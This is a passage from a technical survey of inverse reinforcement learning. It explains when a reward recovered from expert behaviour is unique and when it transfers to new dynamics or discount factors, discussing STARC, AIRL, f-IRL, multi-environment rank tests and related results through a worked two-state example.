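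Skalse and colleagues point out that this problem arises when researchers learn a reward in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real ones. Under their theorem, described in the section on reward domains, the recovered reward can have any averages wherever the dynamics differ. The theorem applies to every data source that an observer could compute from a Q-function, including the policies of all three standard experts.

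The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, but adding one can help the observer predict what the agent will do after the change. Suppose the observer knew that "move" in A averages 0.8 and assumed that every reward lies between −1 and 1. The reward for success would then have to be between 0.75 and 1, and the agent would still move after the change. With a limit of 30 instead of 1, the reward of −4 and 20 is allowed again.

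### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The numerical difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how far apart they are. For example, a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which they compute for particular dynamics and a particular discount factor in three steps:

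1. Replace each reward with a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide the standard form by its length, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference. A standard form of zero stays as it is.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

One way to carry out step 1 is to pick any policy π and replace R(s,a,s') with

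E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

This is the advantage of action a under π. With Euclidean lengths and distances, the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if the standard forms point in exactly opposite directions, which reverses the order.

The table applies these steps to the true reward and two alternatives, using the expert's policy as π. The expert's own actions have an advantage of zero, so only the advantages of staying in A and moving in B remain:

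| | True reward | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move" in A: success, failure | 1, 0 | −4, 20 | −6.2, 28.8 |
| "Move" in B: success, failure | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 7.2, −27.8 |
| Advantages at success rate 0.8 | −0.89, −0.89 | −0.89, −0.89 | −0.89, −0.89 |
| Advantages at success rate 0.9 | −0.95, −0.95 | 0.37, −2.13 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Distance from true reward at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
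| Distance from true reward at 0.9 | 0 | 0.46 | 1 |

The three rewards could not be distinguished by any behaviour at the old success rate, but at the new rate the second alternative ranks all policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If the agent starts in A or B with equal probability, the best policy under this alternative has a true return of 0.05, out of a possible 1.95.

The distance is useful because it limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under two rewards R₁ and R₂, and suppose that R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Skalse and Abate prove that, for some constant U,

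J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

where d is the STARC distance. The left-hand side is the loss under R₁ from switching from π₁ to π₂. They also prove a bound in the other direction, which guarantees that some such switch loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so it matters little which standard form or length a researcher picks.

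Gleave and co-authors proposed an earlier measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. It samples states, actions and next states independently, uses these samples to remove potential shaping, and then measures how strongly the two resulting rewards correlate. It does not use the dynamics, so researchers can apply it without a model of the environment. But it treats rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution as different. With uniform sampling, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the first alternative is 0.87 at every success rate, including 0.8, where the two rewards are equivalent.

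### New dynamics and new discount factors

Skalse and Abate use STARC to show how bad transfer can get. If the new dynamics differ from the old for at least one state and action, every set of rewards that would produce the same expert behaviour contains pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. In the worst case, the true reward and the recovered reward are such a pair.

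A small change in the dynamics can do as much damage as a large one, because larger rewards can compensate for the smaller change. If the success rate rises only from 0.8 to 0.81, a reward of −39.2 for success and 160.8 for failure still averages 0.8 before the change but −1.2 afterwards, so the agent again stays in A.

A new discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping. Suppose the observer's reward contains the shaping term γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s), where γ₁ is the expert's discount factor, and an agent optimises it with a different discount factor γ₂. The terms no longer cancel along a trajectory. Their discounted sum is

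−Φ(s₀) − (γ₂ − γ₁) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent therefore behaves as if each arrival in a state s' carried an extra penalty of (γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s'). In the example, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20. At a discount factor of 0.5, the shaped reward is equivalent to the true one. At 0.6, each arrival in B carries a penalty of 2, which changes the true reward of 1 to −1. The agent then avoids B, and the shaped reward is at distance 1 from the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the discount factor, some pair of indistinguishable rewards is at distance 1 from each other, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state.

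Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem about dynamics relies on rewards that depend on the next state. S'-redistribution cannot change rewards of the form R(s,a), so the observer can no longer choose the averages freely. But these rewards can still lead to the wrong policy when the dynamics change. In the example, a reward of 40.8 for moving in A, 0 for staying in A, −49 for staying in B and −89.8 for moving in B fits the behaviour of both optimal and noisy experts at a success rate of 0.8. At 0.9, the best policy under this reward is to stay in A and leave B. The problem with discount factors also remains, because averaging the shaped reward over next states gives an R(s,a) that leads to the same behaviour.

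### Restricting the reward to the state

Rewards of the form R(s) avoid both failures in the example, because the noisy expert's behaviour determines them up to an added constant. In a task that never ends, this constant does not affect the policy, whatever the dynamics or the discount factor. An agent with a reward of 2 for being in B and 0 for being in A tries to reach B at any success rate above zero. If someone swaps the buttons, it quickly learns to press the other one.

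This remedy works much less well for an optimal expert. A person who always leaves a building by the north exit shows that it is the best of three exits, but not which of the other two is better. Many state-only rewards fit this behaviour, and they lead to different choices if the north exit closes.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the restriction into a practical algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL). Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a discriminator. AIRL's discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and has the form

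D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / [exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s)]

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function to learn. The algorithm repeatedly collects trajectories from the learner, trains D to separate them from the expert's, and updates the policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D shows that this reward equals

f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s)

On average, the second term is the entropy of the policy, so the learner becomes soft-optimal for f with an entropy weight of 1.

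As in GAIL, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere when the learner matches the expert. But here this means that exp(f) equals the expert's action probability, so if f can be any function of state and action, training ends with f = log π(a|s). This reward, which Fu and colleagues call "heavily entangled" with the original dynamics, is the same copy of the policy that failed when someone swapped the buttons.

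To separate the goal from the dynamics, they write f as a reward term g and a shaping term built from a second function h:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

After training, they discard h and keep g. A version of the example in which "move" always succeeds shows how this works. Let the true reward be 2 for being in B and 0 for being in A. A soft-optimal expert then chooses the better button 73 per cent of the time, and its soft values are 2.63 in A and 4.63 in B. With g equal to the true reward and h equal to these values, f matches log π on every step:

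| Step | log π | g(s) + 0.5h(s') − h(s) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −0.31 | 0 + 2.31 − 2.63 = −0.31 |
| A to A | −1.31 | 0 + 1.31 − 2.63 = −1.31 |
| B to B | −0.31 | 2 + 2.31 − 4.63 = −0.31 |
| B to A | −1.31 | 2 + 1.31 − 4.63 = −1.31 |

The four equations determine g and h up to added constants, so any exact solution has g(B) − g(A) = 2. Fu and colleagues prove that g and h are determined up to constants in any deterministic environment with a state-only true reward, provided the dynamics meet a condition described below.

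The proof does not cover random outcomes. In the original example with a success rate of 0.8, a failed "move" and a "stay" both take the agent from A to A, so f has the same value for both. But log π is −0.34 for "move" and −1.23 for "stay". No choice of g and h can match both, so training cannot reach the solution that the proof assumes. Fu and colleagues suggest that f then estimates the advantage from a single observed next state.

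### Which states must be linked

The condition on the dynamics, called decomposability, requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. The two-state example satisfies the condition because the agent can reach both A and B from A in one step.

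The condition fails for an agent that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step. From a white square it can reach only black squares, and vice versa, so no white square is linked to a black one. With a discount factor of 0.5, an observer could add 0.5 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1 from that of every black square without changing the agent's policy. In a new environment where the agent may also stand still, these changes would give it a reason to wait on white squares. Fu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay put in every state.

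In their first theorem, Fu and colleagues state that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are decomposable, a state-only reward that explains the soft-optimal expert gives the right policy under all dynamics. The proof starts from the fact that the recovered and true rewards can differ only by γE[f(s')] − f(s) for some function f of the state. Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that f must be equal at all states reachable from s. They then use the links between states to extend this equality to the whole environment, so the two rewards differ by a constant.

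Equal averages imply equal values of f if each action has one certain outcome, but not if outcomes are random. If both buttons lead to A or B with equal probability, the states are linked, but the expert's behaviour carries no information about a state-only reward. An observer could conclude that the expert prefers A when it prefers B, and this mistake would lead to bad decisions once someone repaired the buttons. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition when the dynamics are random.

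### Does a transferable reward have to be state-only?

In their other theorem, they claim the converse, that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. Potential shaping gives a counterexample. The reward of 1 for arriving in B depends on the next state, but it is a shaped version of the reward of 2 for being in B, so it leads to the same policies under all dynamics if the discount factor stays the same.

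In their proof, Fu and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a good state and a bad one. They attach the reward to the actions instead of the states, with +1 for the action that leads to the good state and −1 for the other. When they swap the two actions' destinations, the agent still takes the action that earns +1, which now leads to the bad state. The example shows that an action-dependent reward can fail, but it does not rule out every reward that depends on the next state.

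The claim is correct for rewards of the form R(s,a). If all actions in a state have the same effect, an agent with a state-only true reward is indifferent between them, so any R(s,a) that is valid under these dynamics must give those actions the same value. For R(s,a,s'), the same argument shows that the reward cannot depend on the action once the next state is fixed. The argument does not exclude potential shaping, so the theorem should say that a reward valid under all dynamics is state-only up to potential shaping.

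The algorithm is still useful despite this correction. If a learner can use the next state freely, it can produce harmless potential shaping, but it can also produce the harmful reward of −4 and 20. Restricting g to the state rules out that harmful reward without requiring a way to tell which next-state rewards are safe.

### Tests on mazes and robots

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on the recovered reward under new dynamics performed optimally. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered something close to the expert's advantages, and an agent trained on that reward under the new dynamics did only slightly better than one acting at random.

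They then tried two larger tasks. In one, a point had to travel around a wall to a goal, and the gap moved from the left side of the maze to the right. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The other methods learned to follow the original path, which the wall now blocked. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of its legs. The table gives the average scores over five runs with the damaged ant, where GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that compares whole trajectories:

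| What the agent used | Score on the damaged ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, copied directly | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on state and action | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The ant trained with AIRL's reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that the expert never showed. This is good evidence that the reward contains more than a copy of the policy. The true reward still produced more than twice the score, so recovery up to a constant in theory did not lead to equal performance in practice. GAN-GCL's failure also shows that a state-only reward is not enough if the method learns badly, since Fu and colleagues say that it did poorly even in the original task.

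A reward learned through adversarial training can also be hard to reuse, because the discriminator only has to correct the learner's current mistakes and can stop penalising earlier ones. A new agent that starts from scratch makes those earlier mistakes again. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, avoid it by learning one fixed reward that is supposed to work from scratch. Their method needs only the states that the expert visits, not its actions. It repeatedly trains a soft-optimal policy on the current state-only reward r, compares the learner's state frequencies ρ with the expert's ρ_E, and adjusts the reward to bring them together. For a run of T steps, the gradient of the difference between the two sets of frequencies is

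(1/αT) × cov(Σ k(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ)), Σ ∇r(sₜ))

where cov is the covariance over the learner's trajectories, ∇r is the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters, and k is a decreasing function that depends on how the researcher measures the difference. For the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, k(u) = −u. The update raises the reward for states on trajectories that pass through places the learner visits too rarely.

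Ni and colleagues tested the rewards by training new agents on them from scratch in the original environments, using one demonstration per task. On four simulated robots, the agents earned between 82 and 102 per cent of the expert's return. On the damaged ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum entropy IRL scored 145.5, both with state-only rewards. The similar scores suggest that restricting the reward to states mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

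Ni and colleagues' comparison with other methods needs some care. Their scores for AIRL and the true reward, 130.3 and 315.5, are identical to those Fu and colleagues published. For GAIL, they list −29.9, which is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze, rather than the −58.8 published for the ant. Ni and colleagues ran their own version of AIRL in the original environments, where it never earned more than 19 per cent of the expert's return.

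### Why AIRL sometimes fails

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for such failures. On-policy training uses only data from the current policy, while off-policy training also reuses data from earlier policies. They argue that the old data make the updates less stable and prevent AIRL from recovering the reward accurately. Once the reward is fixed, reusing old data is an advantage because the new agent needs to collect less new data.

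They therefore use the on-policy algorithm PPO to recover the reward and the off-policy algorithm SAC to train the agent in the new environment. They tested this combination on three maze transfers and two ant transfers, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long, using five random seeds for each. It performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward in all five transfers, while versions that used SAC to recover the reward did poorly. Ni and colleagues had also used SAC inside AIRL, which may explain their low scores.

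Zhang and colleagues also try to show that the dynamics are rarely the obstacle. They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert chooses the actions. The condition is that

rank(P − I) = n − 1

where n is the number of states and the discount factor approaches 1. They then assume that P is unknown and draw each of its rows at random from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all possible sets of probabilities equally likely. Using random matrix theory, they prove that P − I has one singular value of zero. As n grows, the others come close to 1, with a gap of order at most n^(−1/4). The rank condition therefore holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree, and the result still holds if a small number of obstacles make some transitions impossible.

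However, the rank condition does not guarantee that a reward transfers. If both buttons lead to A or B with equal probability, every entry of P is one half and P − I has rank 1, which satisfies the condition for two states. Yet behaviour in this environment gives no information about the reward. The proof fails when it averages over the expert's actions, because this discards the only constraint on the difference between the two rewards, which is that it must be the same for every action.

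When the dynamics are drawn at random for each action, two actions would almost never have identical effects, so state-only rewards may well be recoverable there for a different reason. But under a flat Dirichlet distribution, the agent can jump from any state to almost any other in one step, whereas a maze allows moves only to nearby positions and a robot's body changes gradually. The experiments with PPO and SAC are therefore better evidence about maze and robot tasks than the random matrices are.

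### When the expert cares about actions

All these guarantees assume that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose the expert in the two-state example also loses 0.5 each time it presses "move". A soft-optimal expert then presses the better button 62 per cent of the time in A and 82 per cent in B. No state-only reward can produce this difference, and the closest one still favours B but omits the penalty for pressing "move".

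When the "move" button works 80 per cent of the time, an agent that optimises the state-only reward would choose the same buttons as one that optimises the true reward. If the button wears out and works only 5 per cent of the time, staying in A and earning nothing is better under the true reward. The agent with the state-only reward has no reason to stop pressing "move", so it continues, and its expected true return is −0.76.

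Fu and colleagues' imitation tests may include a case like this. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, while AIRL with a reward on states and actions scored 1,839.8 and the expert scored 1,811.2. The gap between the two versions of AIRL was much smaller on the other three tasks. Fu and colleagues do not explain the Half-Cheetah gap, which could come from a true reward that depends on the actions or from poor training.

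If no state-only reward can explain the observed error rates, the observer has to let the reward depend on the action and remove the ambiguity some other way, such as by using demonstrations from several environments.

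## Conditions under which the reward becomes unique

Many rewards R(s,a) explain why a soft-optimal expert in the two-state example presses the better button 71 per cent of the time. They stop agreeing when the environment changes. Suppose the true reward is 2 for every step that begins in B, and the "move" button wears out until it works only half the time. The table shows how often a soft-optimal expert would press the better button under four rewards that fit the original environment perfectly:

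| Reward R(s,a) | "Move" works 80% of the time | "Move" works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for being in B (true reward) | 71% | 66% |
| 0.8, 0, 1 and 0.2, the old averages for arriving in B | 71% | 70% |
| log π from the original environment | 71% | 71% |
| "Stay" fixed at zero | 71% | 74% |

An observer who watches the expert in both environments sees 71 and then 66 per cent, and can reject the last three rewards.

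### Two environments

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are often enough to reject every wrong reward, apart from those that differ from the true one by a constant. Under the formula for the equivalence class, two rewards that explain the expert in the first environment can differ only by w₁(s) − γE₁[w₁(s')], where w₁ is any function of the state and E₁ averages over next states in that environment. Two rewards that explain the expert in the second environment can differ only by w₂(s) − γE₂[w₂(s')]. A difference that fits both environments must have both forms at once. In the example, the two entries in each row must therefore be equal:

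| State | Action | "Move" works 80% of the time | "Move" works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.5w₁(A) | 0.5w₂(A) |
| B | stay | 0.5w₁(B) | 0.5w₂(B) |
| A | move | 0.9w₁(A) − 0.4w₁(B) | 0.75w₂(A) − 0.25w₂(B) |
| B | move | 0.9w₁(B) − 0.4w₁(A) | 0.75w₂(B) − 0.25w₂(A) |

The "stay" rows imply that w₁ and w₂ are the same function, w. The row for "move" in A then becomes 0.15w(A) = 0.15w(B), so w is constant, and the two rewards differ by the same number everywhere.

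Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')]

for every state and action have only solutions in which at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant. The discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ may also differ. The theorem concerns two soft-optimal experts who have the same reward R(s,a), in a value-distinguishing pair of environments. If the observer knows both policies, the dynamics, the discount factors and the noise level, then either exactly one reward fits both experts, up to an added constant, or no reward does. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

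In the example, the two policies give four log-odds, but the four rewards have only three degrees of freedom once we ignore the constant. There may therefore be no reward that fits both policies, in which case the data contradict the assumption that both experts have the same R(s,a).

### A rank test

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check this condition by computer. The coefficients from the equations form a matrix with one row for each state and action and one column for each unknown value of w₁ and w₂. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. In the example, the matrix has four rows, four columns and rank 3, as required. If the second environment were a copy of the first, the rank would be 2. With three experts, the required rank is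 3n − 1.

The rank test gave 35, the required value, on all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. It also succeeded on a grid of 100 cells where the agent's moves were noisier in one environment than in the other.

Random problems are favourable cases, because their actions almost always have different effects. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid yields a reward that works in both. Unlimited feedback in the second leaves more rewards possible, and some of them fail in the first. Someone teaching a robot would do better to choose informative layouts than to give more demonstrations in one layout.

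An exact rank is also fragile, since a tiny error in an estimated probability can change it. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. If the error in every estimated transition matrix is at most ε (in spectral norm), the true matrix passes the test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds

ε × √(2k) × max(γ₁,γ₂)

In the example, that singular value is 0.084, so the result holds if the observer estimates each success rate to within about 4 percentage points.

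Cao and colleagues note that the second-smallest singular value also affects how strongly errors in the estimated policies distort the reward. If "move" works 79 per cent of the time in the second environment, the pair still passes the exact test, but the expert's rate of correct presses falls by only 0.13 percentage points. The observer would then need about a million presses in each environment to distinguish the true reward from log π at two standard errors. If "move" worked 50 per cent of the time, about 750 presses would be enough.

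### Two discount factors

Two experts in the same environment can also reveal the reward if one is more patient than the other. In the extreme case, one expert has a discount factor of zero and chooses by immediate reward alone, so the log-odds of it choosing one action over another give the difference in their immediate rewards. A patient expert's log-odds also include the value of later states, and the observer can separate this value from the immediate reward by comparing the two experts.

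Rolland and colleagues derive a simpler test for two different discount factors. They subtract the transition matrix of each action from that of a reference action and stack the differences into one matrix. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank n − 1. In the two-state example, there is only one difference matrix, with rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.8), and it has the required rank of 1.

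Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. Their algorithm first used a single expert with a discount factor of 0.95, and found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added an expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. They also proved that two discount factors always suffice for a one-dimensional control problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward.

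The observer has to know both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) extends the rank conditions to any number of experts and notes that a reward that explains all the experts may not exist if the assumed discount factors are wrong.

A wrong assumption can also go unnoticed. In the two-state example, suppose the experts' discount factors are 0.5 and 0.25, but the observer thinks the second is 0.4. A reward R(s,a) still fits both experts exactly: 0 for staying in A, −1.26 for moving in A, 3.58 for staying in B and 4.84 for moving in B. The true values, in the same order, are 0, 0, 2 and 2.

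### Rewards that depend on the next state

The two-environment theorem assumes that R(s,a) stays the same when the dynamics change. A reward of 1 for arriving in B violates this assumption, because its average for "move" in A falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the button wears out. The observer then has to recover R(s,a,s'), and a second environment removes only part of the ambiguity.

In the example, let x and y be the differences between two candidate rewards when "move" in A succeeds and when it fails. As before, the "stay" equations force w₁ and w₂ to be the same function w. The "move" equations for state A become

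0.8x + 0.2y = 0.9w(A) − 0.4w(B)

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.75w(A) − 0.25w(B)

These equations have exactly one solution, x = w(A) − 0.5w(B) and y = 0.5w(A), which is potential shaping with Φ = −w. The same holds in state B. The second environment therefore eliminates S'-redistribution, except on transitions that never happen, but w(A) and w(B) are still free.

More environments with the same discount factor cannot remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping preserves soft-optimal policies under any dynamics. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues also prove this invariance in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

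An expert with another discount factor γ₂ resolves this. If two candidate rewards also fit that expert, their difference must also have the form u(s) − γ₂u(s') on average, for some function u. In the example, w must then be constant whenever γ₂ differs from 0.5. Three experts are therefore enough if two have the same discount factor and different success rates, and the third has a different discount factor. Two experts are not enough because they provide only four log-odds, while the rewards for the six possible transitions have five degrees of freedom after we ignore the constant.

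If an action can lead to m different states, the observer needs at least m environments with linearly independent transition probabilities for that action to remove S'-redistribution.

### Transfer without a unique reward

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, which changes over time independently of the agent and the rest of the state. For example, a farmer may enjoy sunny days, but the choice of crops doesn't affect the weather. A bonus for sunshine adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so we can't infer it from the farmer's behaviour, even if we watch farmers in many climates.

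This ambiguity is harmless for a robot that takes over the farm, since the robot cannot control the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment. This happens exactly when watching another expert in the new environment would not rule out any more rewards. Adding the new environment to the matrix introduces n more unknowns, and the rank must rise by exactly n. If it rises by more, the new environment constrains the reward further, and some of the remaining rewards would not give an optimal policy there.

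They show that two experts with different discount factors are enough to predict behaviour under any third discount factor if the transition matrix of one action commutes with those of all the others. An action that leaves every state unchanged, like "stay" in the example, always satisfies this condition.

In one experiment, researchers tested transfer on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step. The wind is exogenous, so the reward never became unique. After four experts in different wind conditions, further experts gave no new information, and the recovered reward led to an optimal policy under a new distribution of winds. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

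Their other test used a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. With two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the extended matrix reached its full rank of 803. This made the three weights unique. The constant was also unique, because no combination of these features is constant.

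### When one environment is enough

A deadline can take the place of a second expert, because an expert near the end of a task behaves like one with a shorter planning horizon. Suppose "move" always works, the reward is 2 for each step that begins in B, and the task ends after two steps. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters. A soft-optimal expert presses each button half the time, which shows that both buttons give the same reward within each state. On the first step, the expert in A presses "move" 73 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. The log-odds equal 0.5 × (R(B) − R(A)), so the reward in B is 2 higher than in A.

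*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions for a unique reward when the dynamics are deterministic, the horizon is known and the reward R(s,a) does not change during the task. As in maximum entropy IRL, the probabilities of trajectories from the same starting state determine the differences between their returns. Each difference gives a linear equation in the rewards along the two trajectories. The rewards are unique up to a constant if the possible trajectories are varied enough to provide the equations needed to solve for them.

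To test whether a task determines the reward, Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for every state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. If the agent can get from any pair to any other, a task with a long enough horizon determines the reward if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. If the agent could be at any pair after T₀ steps, a horizon of 2T₀ is sufficient. The test takes time proportional to the number of arrows.

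An agent that can stand still passes the test, because standing still is a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze should let the mouse stay in place. The chessboard agent from the previous section fails the test because all its loops have even length.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics and a known final reward. This requires every state to be reachable at the same time step, and different sequences of actions to produce n linearly independent lists of the expected discounted time in each state. If the reward can change from step to step, comparing behaviour at different times no longer works in this way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead narrows down such rewards by also assuming sparsity or low rank.

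Cao and colleagues prove that, without a deadline, a state-only reward that explains a soft-optimal expert is unique up to a constant exactly when no function of the state except a constant has the same expected next value under every action. This is the same rank condition as for two discount factors. The result also corrects the earlier theorem of Fu and colleagues for random outcomes. Their requirement that all states be linked is enough if every state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

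### Experiments that the learner chooses

A learner can measure an optimal expert's reward by choosing which tasks the expert performs, even though the expert makes no mistakes to count. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person has the same state-only reward in every task, such as a concern for health or for obeying the law. Each task adds its own reward, which the learner knows, and the person acts optimally for the sum.

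The procedure is a binary search. Suppose the reward for A is 0 and the reward for B is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The person starts in B and may either stay there or leave for A permanently. If the person stays, the reward for B is at least 0, and the learner subtracts 0.5 from it in the next task. If the person now leaves, the original reward is at most 0.5, and the learner next subtracts 0.25 instead. Each demonstration halves the range, so seven are enough to come within 0.01. With more states, the learner can run all the searches in the same tasks, so the number of demonstrations is on the order of log(1/ε) for accuracy ε and does not grow with the number of states.

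The known task rewards also determine the reward's scale, which an optimal expert's behaviour normally does not. In an earlier paper, Amin and Singh changed only the environments, and Cao and colleagues note that this determined the reward up to a scale and a constant.

The learner usually can't choose what a person does all day. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, and the person gives a demonstration only when the learner's policy loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts optimally for its centre. Each mistake shows on which side of a plane through the centre the true reward lies, so the learner discards the other half and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. For d unknown reward parameters, Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most

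2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε)

With 10 parameters and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is about 1,065 mistakes. They also prove that any algorithm must make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, so it may be possible to lower the upper bound. If the person shows only sampled trajectories instead of the full visit frequencies, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

This guarantee limits the learner's mistakes but does not make the reward unique. If the same task arrives every day, the learner can keep copying the first demonstration and never learn more about the reward. It will make new mistakes only when a new task depends on the missing information.

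### Games

In a game, the other players are part of each player's environment, so a player can change an opponent's environment by changing strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader, such as a ranger, who commits to a strategy, and a noisy follower, such as a poacher, who responds to it.

Suppose the ranger patrols the north or the south of a park with equal probability. A poacher who gains 1 by avoiding the ranger and loses 1 by meeting them has an average reward of zero in either place, and so goes to each place half the time. A poacher who doesn't care about the ranger does the same. If the ranger patrols the north 80 per cent of the time, the first poacher, with a noise level of 1, goes south 77 per cent of the time, and the second still goes there 50 per cent of the time. As with S'-redistribution, the poachers' original behaviour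 depends only on an average reward, here taken over the ranger's actions.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no fixed strategy for the leader reveals enough about the follower's reward to guarantee a good strategy later, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore keeps choosing new strategies that provide information about this reward. For d reward parameters and K interactions, the leader's loss is at most on the order of d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a worst-case lower bound proportional to √(d/K). The dependence on K therefore cannot improve much, and halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. The bounds still differ by a factor of √d.

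More players also require more samples. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-player bound in which the number of samples grows with the number of states multiplied by both players' numbers of actions, and with 1/ε².

### Whether the expert keeps the same reward

Researchers can easily keep the reward fixed for simulated robots while changing the environment. Rolland and colleagues point to research that varies friction or the mass of objects. For people, they suggest watching one expert while the environment changes over time, as it constantly does in finance. Assuming that one investor's goals stay the same is more plausible than assuming that two investors have the same goals, but one investor's goals may also change over the years. Similarly, a mouse that has just eaten may value cheese less on its second run through the maze.

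An expert's discount factor is harder to vary than the environment, since two people with different discount factors probably differ in other ways too. An experimenter can get around this by ending the task at random, which changes how much a single expert should discount the future and can leave their preferences the same. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, and the expert doesn't care what happens afterwards, an expert with a discount factor of 0.5 should plan as if it were 0.4.

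Amin and colleagues also make the assumption easier to accept by dividing the reward into a personal part and a task part. A person's goal can change, from coffee in the morning to a parking space in the afternoon, as long as the learner knows each goal and the person's other concerns stay the same.

An expert with a fixed reward still needs time to notice a change in the environment. Suppose the "move" button now works half the time, but the expert still believes it works 80 per cent of the time. The expert keeps pressing the better button 71 per cent of the time, as log π predicts. An observer who assumes the expert knows the new success rate would pass the rank test, find a reward that is unique up to a constant, and conclude that the expert cares only about which buttons it presses.

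## When the assumed model of the expert is wrong

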